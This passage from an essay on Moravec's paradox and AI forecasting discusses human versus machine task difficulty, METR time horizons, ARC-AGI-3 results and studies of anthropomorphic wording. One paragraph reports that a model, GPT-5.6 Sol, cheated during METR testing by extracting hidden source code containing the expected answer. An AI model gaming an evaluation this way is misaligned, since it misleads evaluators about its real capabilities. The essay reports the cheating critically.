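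Andrew Ng's one-second rule for what AI can automate is a more doubtful example. Mitchell says it echoes Simon and vastly underestimates unconscious thought. But Simon dismissed perception, whereas Ng was speaking after deep learning had made great progress on it. A neural network can learn even an enormously complex process from enough examples. Ng's rule fails when the second of thought draws on wide knowledge. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to run after it, based on knowledge of balls and children that is mostly not visible in the scene.

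DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" Her counterexample is charades, which she takes from Gary Marcus. Children can play it, but it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Go is near the top of a scale of difficulty for humans. People who forget that the scale is based on humans will assume that a machine able to play Go can soon do everything humans find easier.

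Knowing about the paradox does not seem to keep forecasters from being too optimistic. In 1984, Moravec himself predicted human-equivalent machines in twenty years, and moderately good perception and movement in less than ten. He knew very well that seeing and walking were hard. His forecast was too early because he extrapolated the growth of computing power and assumed that the programs would follow. His case counts against Mitchell's claim that mistaken intuitions about intelligence cause the optimism, because he had corrected the intuition and was still far too optimistic.

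### A weak claim and a strong one

People use the name "Moravec's paradox" for two claims. The weak version is that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. The strong version is that the easier a task is for people, the harder it is to automate.

Mitchell's wording leans toward the strong version. She writes that the things we do without much thought "turn out to be the hardest challenges for machines", though she says only that the things we find hard are "often" easier for them. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors also state the paradox strongly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), saying that computers struggle with the tasks we find easiest.

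Her argument needs only the weak version, that a task's difficulty for humans tells us little about its difficulty for machines. Suppose a forecaster reasons that machines will soon converse because a machine has mastered Go and conversation is easier than Go. If the weak version is true, this reasoning fails, even if the order of difficulty isn't reversed for machines.

The weak version doesn't explain why forecasters would be too optimistic overall, since a poor guide should make them expect some abilities too early and others too late. One answer is that human-level AI requires all the abilities at once. Suppose a forecaster expects four abilities to take 20 years each, and they actually take 5, 10, 15 and 50 years. The forecast is right on average, but a machine with all four abilities arrives 30 years late because the slowest one sets the date. Mitchell doesn't make this argument, though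 it would help her case. It applies only to goals that need every ability, so a forecast of when machines will prove new theorems could still be either too early or too late.

### The tasks nobody mentions

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan challenged the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. He argues that researchers repeat it as fact although nobody has ever tested it. A test would involve taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. He says researchers who find the paradox obvious have looked at only two corners of that plot, the tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI and those that are hard for people but easy for AI.

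Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, interest researchers because people show that the skill is possible. Companies invest in tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because they are so useful. Few researchers discuss tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Programmers automate thousands of the easy ones, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, without comment. There is little progress to report on the hard ones, such as picking future hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

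An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 of each kind, and researchers pay attention to only 10 of the tasks in each neglected corner:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 noticed | 100 tasks, all noticed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, all noticed | 100 tasks, 10 noticed |

To find the correlation in a table like this, we multiply the two cells where people and machines agree, subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For all 400 tasks, this gives (100 × 100 − 100 × 100) / 40,000, which is 0. For only the tasks that researchers notice, every row and column adds up to 110, and the correlation is (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / 12,100, or about −0.82, so human and machine difficulty appear strongly inversely related even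 though they are unrelated across the full set of tasks.

The same neglect could even make a positive correlation look negative. If 150 tasks were easy for both people and machines, 150 were hard for both, 50 were easy only for people, and 50 were easy only for machines, the correlation would be 0.5. Someone who noticed only a tenth of the tasks in the first two groups, but all of the others, would calculate about −0.54.

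An earlier LessWrong post made the same objection. Its author attributed the paradox to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People tend to forget that single-digit sums are easy for both people and computers. The post concluded that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are only weakly related, rather than opposites, which is the weak version of the paradox.

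Doubts about the paradox are older than its name. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Allen Newell (1983), who had worked with Simon on the first AI programs, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and the abilities we share with animals very difficult. He traced the myth to a split between two groups of researchers. One wrote symbol-manipulating programs for games, theorems and puzzles, while the other built systems based on continuous quantities to recognise letters, speech and images. Each group chose the tasks that suited its tools, so comparing reasoning with recognition also meant comparing two methods and two communities.

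Money also distorted the comparison. In a 1998 article that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies has published, Moravec wrote that the computers available to AI researchers hardly gained any power between 1960 and 1990. Chess was the main public exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies, which lent the programmers their best machines. Without that prestige, chess might have looked much harder for computers.

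Narayanan's objection is a serious problem for the strong version but doesn't affect the weak one, which requires only that many tasks fall in the two corners researchers do notice. The objection also doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. A correlation is meaningful only once someone specifies which tasks count and how much. There is no official list of all tasks, and anyone can fill a corner by splitting one task into a thousand. A forecaster of human-level AI would probably count the things people do for a living or at home, and could leave out both noughts and crosses and undeciphered scripts.

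Two studies from later in 2026 provide partial tests. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how long people took on several kinds of puzzle with how much text AI models generated while reasoning about them. Across all the puzzles, models tended to generate less text on those that took people longer. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, and mazes were the hardest for the models. But within each kind, the puzzles that were harder for people were mostly also harder for models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72.

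In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the tasks that would take a person longer were generally harder for AI systems. The systems found 76 percent of tasks hard among those that would take a person over two hours, and 44 percent among those that would take less than half an hour. Only 11 percent of these short tasks were easy for the systems, largely because the tasks required perception and interaction with the screen.

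Neither study samples human work as a whole, but together they suggest that how hard a task is for people is a decent guide to how hard it is for AI only when the tasks compared are of the same kind. A long sum is harder than a short one for both people and machines, but that doesn't tell us whether sums are harder than mazes for a machine. Mitchell's examples, such as Go and charades, compare different kinds of task, where human difficulty is a less reliable guide.

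### Whether reasoning is easy

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in small closed worlds with fixed rules. STRIPS, for example, planned how a robot should push blocks around. In law or scientific research, a reasoner must also know countless ordinary facts and see which of them matter. This takes common sense, which believers in the paradox class as easy for people and hard for machines, so open-ended reasoning is hard for machines too. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

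A defender can answer that Moravec said much the same. In 1988 he called reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older knowledge supports it. In *The Universal Robot* he counted common sense, like perception, as hard for machines. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no information about what a bicycle, a person or a disease was. He thought reasoning was easy for machines when a person had first supplied a small amount of clear and correct information.

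Moravec's paradox can be defended if it covers only reasoning about facts that people have already organized. But on that reading, it doesn't predict that machines will soon outdo lawyers or scientists, whose work includes organizing the facts. Anyone who cites it for that prediction needs further evidence that machines have acquired the common sense that organizing facts requires.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People cited it as a standard case of the paradox until deep learning dramatically improved object recognition around 2012. He points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s and lacked only suitable chips. A forecaster relying on the paradox would have had no warning of the breakthrough, and he thinks the paradox now gives false comfort to people who expect robotics to stay difficult.

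But the delay fits Moravec's explanation fairly well. He had argued in 1984 that computers were "simply too puny" for vision, however cleverly people programmed them, and vision did improve once the computing power was available. He was wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the fads that produce a showcase demonstration and then bog down on real problems. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect perception to need a lot of computing power, but it can't be used to predict when somebody will find a way to use that power.

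### An order of automation

The most careful attempt to forecast with the paradox is *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Erdil starts from the weak version, that a task's difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. He then tries to explain when the two differ.

Erdil first argues that our genes can't contain finished skills, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to record, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Genes must instead specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns. He estimates that a brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations by the age of thirty. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computing and far more data, yet people were still better at many things. He concludes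 that the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

For Erdil, these skills must be old, and being better at them must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but he thinks being unusually good at it brought little advantage when every other member of the species was bad at it.

Erdil proposes finding such skills today by looking at how much people differ. Natural selection tends to leave everyone about equally good at skills that have long been important. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than another person's, but one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. We call mathematics hard because we notice the gap between ordinary people and the best. Erdil's rule is that the larger this gap is among people with equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task.

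He expects early automation of software engineering, fiction, music, digital art, and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. He also includes substantial parts of senior management, though he expects the law and a shortage of data to keep people in those posts. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity. Working in person is not enough to protect a job such as a pharmacist's, which is not physically demanding.

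Erdil's rule makes a prediction that could fail, unlike most uses of the paradox. Its weakness is that it relies on how much people differ at a task. Almost everyone can count to ten, so the rule implies that counting to ten should be hard to automate. People can be equally good at something because evolution perfected it or because it is very simple, and the rule doesn't distinguish these cases. Counting to ten is one of the easy tasks that Narayanan describes as neglected.

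Erdil also expects AI to do better where training data are plentiful, as they are for software. If programmers lose work before plumbers, that might be because programming is a recent skill or because the web is full of code. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies the paradox to American jobs, measures these two factors separately, using differences between people for the first and the abundance of data for the second. Erdil calls his picture speculative and recommends it as one signal among several.

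### If chess was easy

In 2021 a commenter in the EA Forum discussion of Mitchell's essay agreed that the paradox is important, but added that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, we should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are also easy for them.

Mitchell uses the paradox only to make forecasters more cautious. She says that Go was never as hard as it looked, so winning at it proves less than people think. The same reasoning applies to any other task that seems hard because humans are bad at it. Proving theorems is the obvious candidate, since few people can do it and evolution never selected for it. The strong version of the paradox implies that proving theorems should be easy for machines, while the weak version only removes our reason for expecting it to be hard.

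Another commenter replied that chess and Go are finite games, with a fixed board and a limited number of moves at every turn, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. The difference is real and resembles Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains, but it separates mathematics from physics as much as it separates either from chess. Choosing a question worth asking in mathematics is open-ended, but checking a formal proof is as mechanical as checking for checkmate, whereas a physicist has to wait for an experiment to test an answer.

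Some mathematics had been easy for machines long before. Moravec's 1998 article mentions a program called EQP, which in 1996 settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks on a computer of very modest power.

This matters less for forecasts of when machines will do everything people do, because that date still depends on the last ability they acquire, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of what AI will do before then. Erdil expects AI research to be among the tasks automated early, and a machine that was good at AI research might speed up the automation of the rest. A forecaster who took full account of Mitchell's second fallacy could therefore come to expect human-level AI sooner than before.

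## How machines have done on tasks people find easy and tasks people find hard

Both versions of Moravec's paradox compare what is hard for people with what is hard for machines, so testing them requires measuring both kinds of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is for people by how long they take to complete it.

### Timing people at work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

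The researchers hired professionals with about five years of experience, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. (For 21 tasks they had to estimate.) Twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the same tasks, about eight times each. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

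Here t is the time people take to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, and σ turns the resulting 0 into one half. The model then has an even chance of success, which is why METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon.

When task length is measured in base-2 logarithms, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages about 0.6 on these tasks, which makes the factor about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon should then succeed on 65 percent of half-hour tasks, 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. It should reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues'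 report that 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. But both horizons come from the same curve, and METR (2026) warns in a note on the method's limits that getting better at its hardest tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon.

The logarithm of the time a task takes people accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' average success rates. That is a close fit, but the tasks range from one second to many hours, and even a crude measure of difficulty would do well over such a range. Human time is much less useful for predicting success on tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Factors other than length decided most of GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded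 every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How models compare with people also depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Like the contractors, a model usually starts a repair without already knowing the program.

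Even so, software tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for machines too. The strong version of the paradox, that tasks harder for people are easier for machines, is wrong for software.

### From code to the computer screen

In a 2025 study, METR estimated models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, competition mathematics and hard science questions. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, such as changing a setting or filling in a form.

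Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes for code and two minutes for screen work, and β is 0.6 for both. On a task that takes a person ten minutes, the model should succeed 88 percent of the time if the task is coding and 20 percent if it is screen work. A forecaster therefore needs to know the kind of task, as well as how long it takes a person, to predict the model's success rate well.

These horizons are rough because nobody had timed a proper sample of people on most of the benchmarks. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's authors, timed himself on 28 problems from a mathematics benchmark and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, the main screen benchmark, the study used the lengths of recorded demonstrations and had to assume the value of β. It would be unsurprising if any of these estimates were off by a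 factor of two or three, but that would not close a 40-fold gap.

Screen work seems to fit Moravec's paradox, because people with no special training can do most of it and the machines failed at the part closest to seeing and moving. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 percent of them. The models often described the right steps in detail and then clicked in the wrong place. But the length of the screen tasks that models could complete was doubling about as fast as it was for software tasks, and METR put screen work only about two years behind. Epoch AI reported that the best systems of the time scored a little over 40 percent on OSWorld, compared with about 73 percent for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. The paradox correctly identifies where the machines were weak, but a two-year lag is little support for a long forecast.

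The method worked poorly in other domains. A video's length barely predicts whether a model can answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Length is also a poor measure of human effort, since a person can skip through a long video to the relevant scene. On the science questions, the time people needed did predict the failures of weaker models, but the best models did nearly as well on questions that took people a long time as on quick ones.

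### A working week, on some tasks

Time horizons have grown much longer since. Kwa and colleagues measured two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It released a harder set in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that on this set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

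Cheating has made the recent measurements harder to trust. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Finding an answer this way doesn't show how hard a problem the model can solve, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

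OpenAI has published figures for its own research work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks and probably closer to what employers care about. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of assignments estimated to take two to four hours and 35 percent of those estimated to take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. In the October figures, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6, which is close to the factor on METR's tasks.

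The kind of work made a bigger difference. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. The odds of success differ by a factor of eleven, as much as five doublings of task length would produce. Some of this difference may be due to length, if monitoring jobs are shorter. An untrained person would not call either job easy.

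Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The first claim looks right, since agents that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour assignments are far from being able to do a week's work. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI counts any human intervention as a failure and the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways. It also covers AI's progress on professional work, so we can't tell from it whether the obstacle is the tasks people find easy or the ones they find hard.

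### Puzzles built to be easy for people

A more direct test of the paradox is to collect tasks that people can do and machines can't, then see whether machines become able to do them. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, has been doing this with a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a transformed copy, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive puzzles to environments where a system must adapt as it goes.

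"Easy for people" can mean that at least one person in a group can do a task, or that nearly everyone can. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, which could be true even if no single person can solve them all. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker solved only 60 percent of the puzzles. If ten people each have a 60 percent chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. The group will then solve nearly every puzzle, although each member misses about four in ten. Moravec, by contrast, was writing about the skills of a one-year-old, which most one-year-olds have.

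When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. That low score is poor evidence for the paradox, because the foundation had set out to find tasks that people do better than machines. Kwa and colleagues similarly complain that benchmark designers in general pick tasks current models struggle with. How long scores stay low matters more than the score at release.

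Earlier results on ARC-AGI-3 stood for about half a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The average reduction was 51.7 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

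The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game state to the model, returns its moves, and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The scores differed most when Astra was set to reason less. At medium effort, it scored 38.6 percent with the Standard harness and 98.4 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

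OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics, but the model did badly on these games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of that game once the company let it keep its reasoning and condense the record.

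A model that could prove theorems but not finish a simple puzzle game would have been a perfect example of Moravec's paradox. Much of the contrast turned out to come from the model losing its earlier reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems fair to allow a harness that preserves a model's reasoning. The gain since March is very large with or without it. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because, as Live Science notes, rival developers cannot use the adapter.

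ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The games are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and few situations outside games work that way. Whether Astra solves the games as people do is a separate question. But a forecaster who expected these puzzles to stay hard for machines because people find them manageable would have been wrong within months.

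### Mathematics and judgment

Few people can do competition mathematics. METR included a mock AIME, a three-hour American school contest of fifteen problems, and based its human times on a student who would solve about ten, roughly one of the 250 best in the country. In 2025 the models' horizon on these problems was doubling about every three months. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

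In 2026 the claims moved on to problems that nobody had solved, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. In November the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was 17.4 million lines long at first, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

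A blogger's report is weak evidence for such a major claim. Lean removes the usual worry about a gap in the argument, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved is the Riemann Hypothesis. Because the credit is joint, it is also unclear how much of the work was Alpoge's.

In September, Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the mathematical results announced over the summer were less novel than they first appeared. This is a good reason to be careful about calling them discoveries. It matters less for Moravec's paradox, which concerns how hard a task is for people, because a proof assembled from known methods can still be too hard for all but a few of them.

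So mathematics has gone the way the strong version of the paradox predicts, but other tasks that people find hard have not. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

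Designing a good evaluation is hard for both experts and machines. Narayanan objects that believers in the paradox overlook such tasks, and METR had to look for this one. The sample is tiny, and the people who judged the designs are themselves professional evaluation designers. Still, anyone who holds that tasks hard for people are easy for machines has to explain why a system can settle a conjecture but can't write a usable test.

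A likely explanation is that proofs are easy to check. Developers have improved models at code and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time. The method needs a quick and reliable score. A computer can run code or check a proof in Lean, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan applies the same point to law. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn immediately which ones it won, but there is no comparable way to grade millions of legal arguments.

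This account explains several of the results better than either version of the paradox does, including why models improved at mathematics and competitive programming together, and why they improved so quickly on ARC-AGI-3, where a program can tell at once whether a level has been won. It explains screen work less well. A computer can usually check whether a setting has been changed, yet models were far behind on such tasks in 2025. Perhaps developers had not trained them much on these tasks, or perhaps clicking accurately takes a kind of vision that the models lacked, which is close to what Moravec had in mind.

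How easily a task can be checked is unrelated to how hard people find it. Some easy tasks can be checked at once and some can't, and the same is true of hard ones. If checkability mostly determines how hard a task is for machines, then human difficulty should be a poor guide to machine difficulty, as the weak version says, but evolution would explain little of the mismatch.

### Work that needs a body

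None of the scores so far comes from a physical task, and Moravec's and Mitchell's arguments should hold up best for physical work. Narayanan concedes that for a robot built to beat grandmasters, choosing the moves is easy and placing the pieces on the board is hard.

Driving is the only physical task for which METR reports a trend. The time Tesla's driving software could go without a human taking over had been doubling about every 20 months, compared with every three months for the equivalent measure in contest mathematics. The data came largely from owners who volunteered their records and may have used the system mainly on roads where they expected it to work well. METR also notes that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, was probably well ahead of Tesla. Moravec would have expected slower progress in driving, but driving is also hard to learn by trial and error, because crashes do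 damage and developers can't repeat them quickly in large numbers.

Driving is a poor stand-in for housework. A car has a few controls and mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot that clears a table has to pick up a wet glass, a bent fork and a napkin, each with a different grip, in a kitchen it may never have seen. A video of a robot doing this once is weak evidence for a forecaster, because the company chose which attempt to show. A more useful measure is the share of attempts that succeed across many unfamiliar homes without remote control, compared with the share for a person given the same chores. METR's method could be applied directly to these figures. Most people clear a table in a few minutes, and the question would be whether a robot that completes a two-minute chore half the time is more like a model from 2019 or one from 2025.

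### Charades

Mitchell gave no score for her example of charades. The game involves two tasks, acting out a word or title without speaking and guessing what another player is acting out.

In charades, existing models come closest to being able to do the guessing. They can answer questions about short videos, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but picking an answer from a list is easier than coming up with *Gone with the Wind* after watching a man blow at his own hand. The guesser also has to ignore anything the actor does by accident.

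To mime a film title, a model needs a body, or at least an animated figure it can control. It has to choose a gesture that its particular audience will understand, notice when they guess wrong, and try another. A language model can already write a plan for the mime, but carrying it out would require the skills that Moravec considered hardest, and adjusting to the audience would require some idea of what they are thinking.

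A simple, fair test would have people and machines draw from the same list of words under the same time limit, while an experimenter counted how often each side guessed the other's words. Someone who judged difficulty by how long a task takes would expect machines to do well, since a round lasts only a minute or two.

Having machines practice with each other worked very well for Go, but it would help much less with charades, because nothing would keep their gestures understandable to people. If raising the left elbow happened to work for *Casablanca*, the machines would keep doing it, and they would win every round using gestures that no person could follow.

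## Words for minds applied to programs

Mitchell's third fallacy is taking words such as "read" and "think" literally when people apply them to programs. The idea comes from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about the names researchers gave to parts of their own programs.

### UNDERSTAND and G0034

Programmers can name the parts of a program however they like, because the names are there only for people. If a programmer has called the main loop UNDERSTAND and then changes the name throughout to G0034, the program will run exactly as before.

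McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, argued that AI researchers were misleading themselves by naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. A researcher who wants to make a program understand English, and calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, has "until proven innocent" assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone, including the researcher, still believes that it does some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, which has the same title, McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

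A meaningless name works as a test but is little use in daily work. McDermott also suggested names that describe what a program does. Simon, Newell and a colleague had called one of their early programs the General Problem Solver. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's complaint that the name caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He thought it should have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which roughly describes the method and leaves open whether the program can solve problems in general.

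### When a name is wishful

A wishful mnemonic is a word for a mental ability that someone applies to a program because they hope, but haven't shown, that the program has that ability. Many mental words for programs are more innocent.

Some of these words are shorthand for an exact phrase. Mitchell quotes David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, as saying that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end of one match. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning as it plays, so Silver could have said, with very little loss of meaning, that the estimate became high only near the end. The LessWrong reviewer similarly finds it easy to replace "AlphaGo's goal" with a statement about its loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

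Mitchell's example from IBM is harder to defend. An executive said that Watson "can read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". An exact claim might be that Watson can process those texts and search them for passages relevant to a question. That claim would impress a hospital much less, because a person who has read a medical text can usually say what it means for a patient, while a search program may not be able to.

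Other mental words are metaphors. "Neural network" compares a program to a brain, which does no harm as long as nobody draws conclusions about the program from facts about brains. Mitchell still counts "neural" as wishful because these programs differ so much from brains.

A word can also become a technical term and lose its everyday meaning. People don't expect a computer's "memory" to work like a person's. By 1976, McDermott wrote, "GPS" had become a "colorless term" for a program that solved puzzles rather stupidly. "Learning" has only partly lost its everyday meaning. Specialists use it for any program that improves at a task as it processes data. But Mitchell points out that people can usually apply what they have learned in other contexts, while machine learning has a subfield, transfer learning, devoted to getting programs to do so.

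LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that much of today's AI vocabulary has both a technical and an everyday sense. Writers can use a psychological word for its force while hedging what it commits them to. The word "strategic" suggests that they do this on purpose, which is difficult to prove, but a reader who takes the everyday meaning will be misled whether or not the ambiguity is deliberate.

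### From the word to the forecast

For wishful mnemonics to distort forecasts, three things have to happen:

1. Someone applies a word for a human ability to a program.
2. Listeners assume that the program also has the other abilities that go with it in people.
3. They base a forecast on the abilities they have assumed.

It is natural, but can be wrong, to assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in programs. Suppose 90 percent of people who can answer questions about a medical textbook can also apply it to a new patient, but only 20 percent of programs that can answer the questions can. Someone who hears that a program has "read" the textbook, and reasons as if it were a person, will be 90 percent sure that it can handle new patients, when they should be only 20 percent sure. The program can answer questions about the book, but that is weaker evidence of the second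 ability in a program than in a person.

Mitchell's quotations show that people apply these words to programs. She offers much less evidence that the words change what anyone believes. Researchers have since tested whether they do by describing the same system in two ways.

### Changing the description

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and a language tutor, and wrote two short pitches for each, one with humanlike language and one without. The 954 participants saw pairs of products, each with one humanlike pitch and one plain one, and chose the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output.

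The wording made almost no difference overall. Participants chose the product with the humanlike pitch 51 percent of the time, whether the question was about their own trust or about output. They made nearly 5,000 choices on each question. If we treat those choices as independent, a true preference much above 52 percent would be unlikely to produce this result.

Words for thinking, such as "know" or "believe", did seem to matter at first. When asked which product they themselves would trust, participants in the first study chose the one pitched with these words 56.5 percent of the time. In the second study, Inie and colleagues moved the words to other products, and the figure fell to 49.8 percent. The original products, now described as agents that act on their own, still did better with the humanlike pitch. The effect probably came more from those products, which included financial and personal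 assistants, than from the words for thinking.

Since participants had to choose one product from each pair, many were choosing the one they disliked less. This kind of study can't show whether humanlike language raises or lowers people's opinion of AI in general.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing forecasts. Their participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles on language models or recommendation systems. One of the questions was whether AI would be as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. Where one version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

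Hou and colleagues analysed the 815 usable responses with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. On 12 of 13 measures, including the one about doctors' competence, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference. The data were inconclusive on the corresponding question about teachers. For language models alone, they weakly favoured an effect on that question, but one weak result out of thirteen is not very surprising.

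To check that a single reading session could change people's minds, the researchers gave another group articles about the dangers of AI. This group came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society, but overall their answers about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The data were seven times more probable if there was no shift than if there was one. If articles about AI's dangers can't change people's forecasts about work, we should not expect replacing "think" with "mechanisms" to have much effect on them. The study is therefore better evidence about general attitudes than about forecasts.

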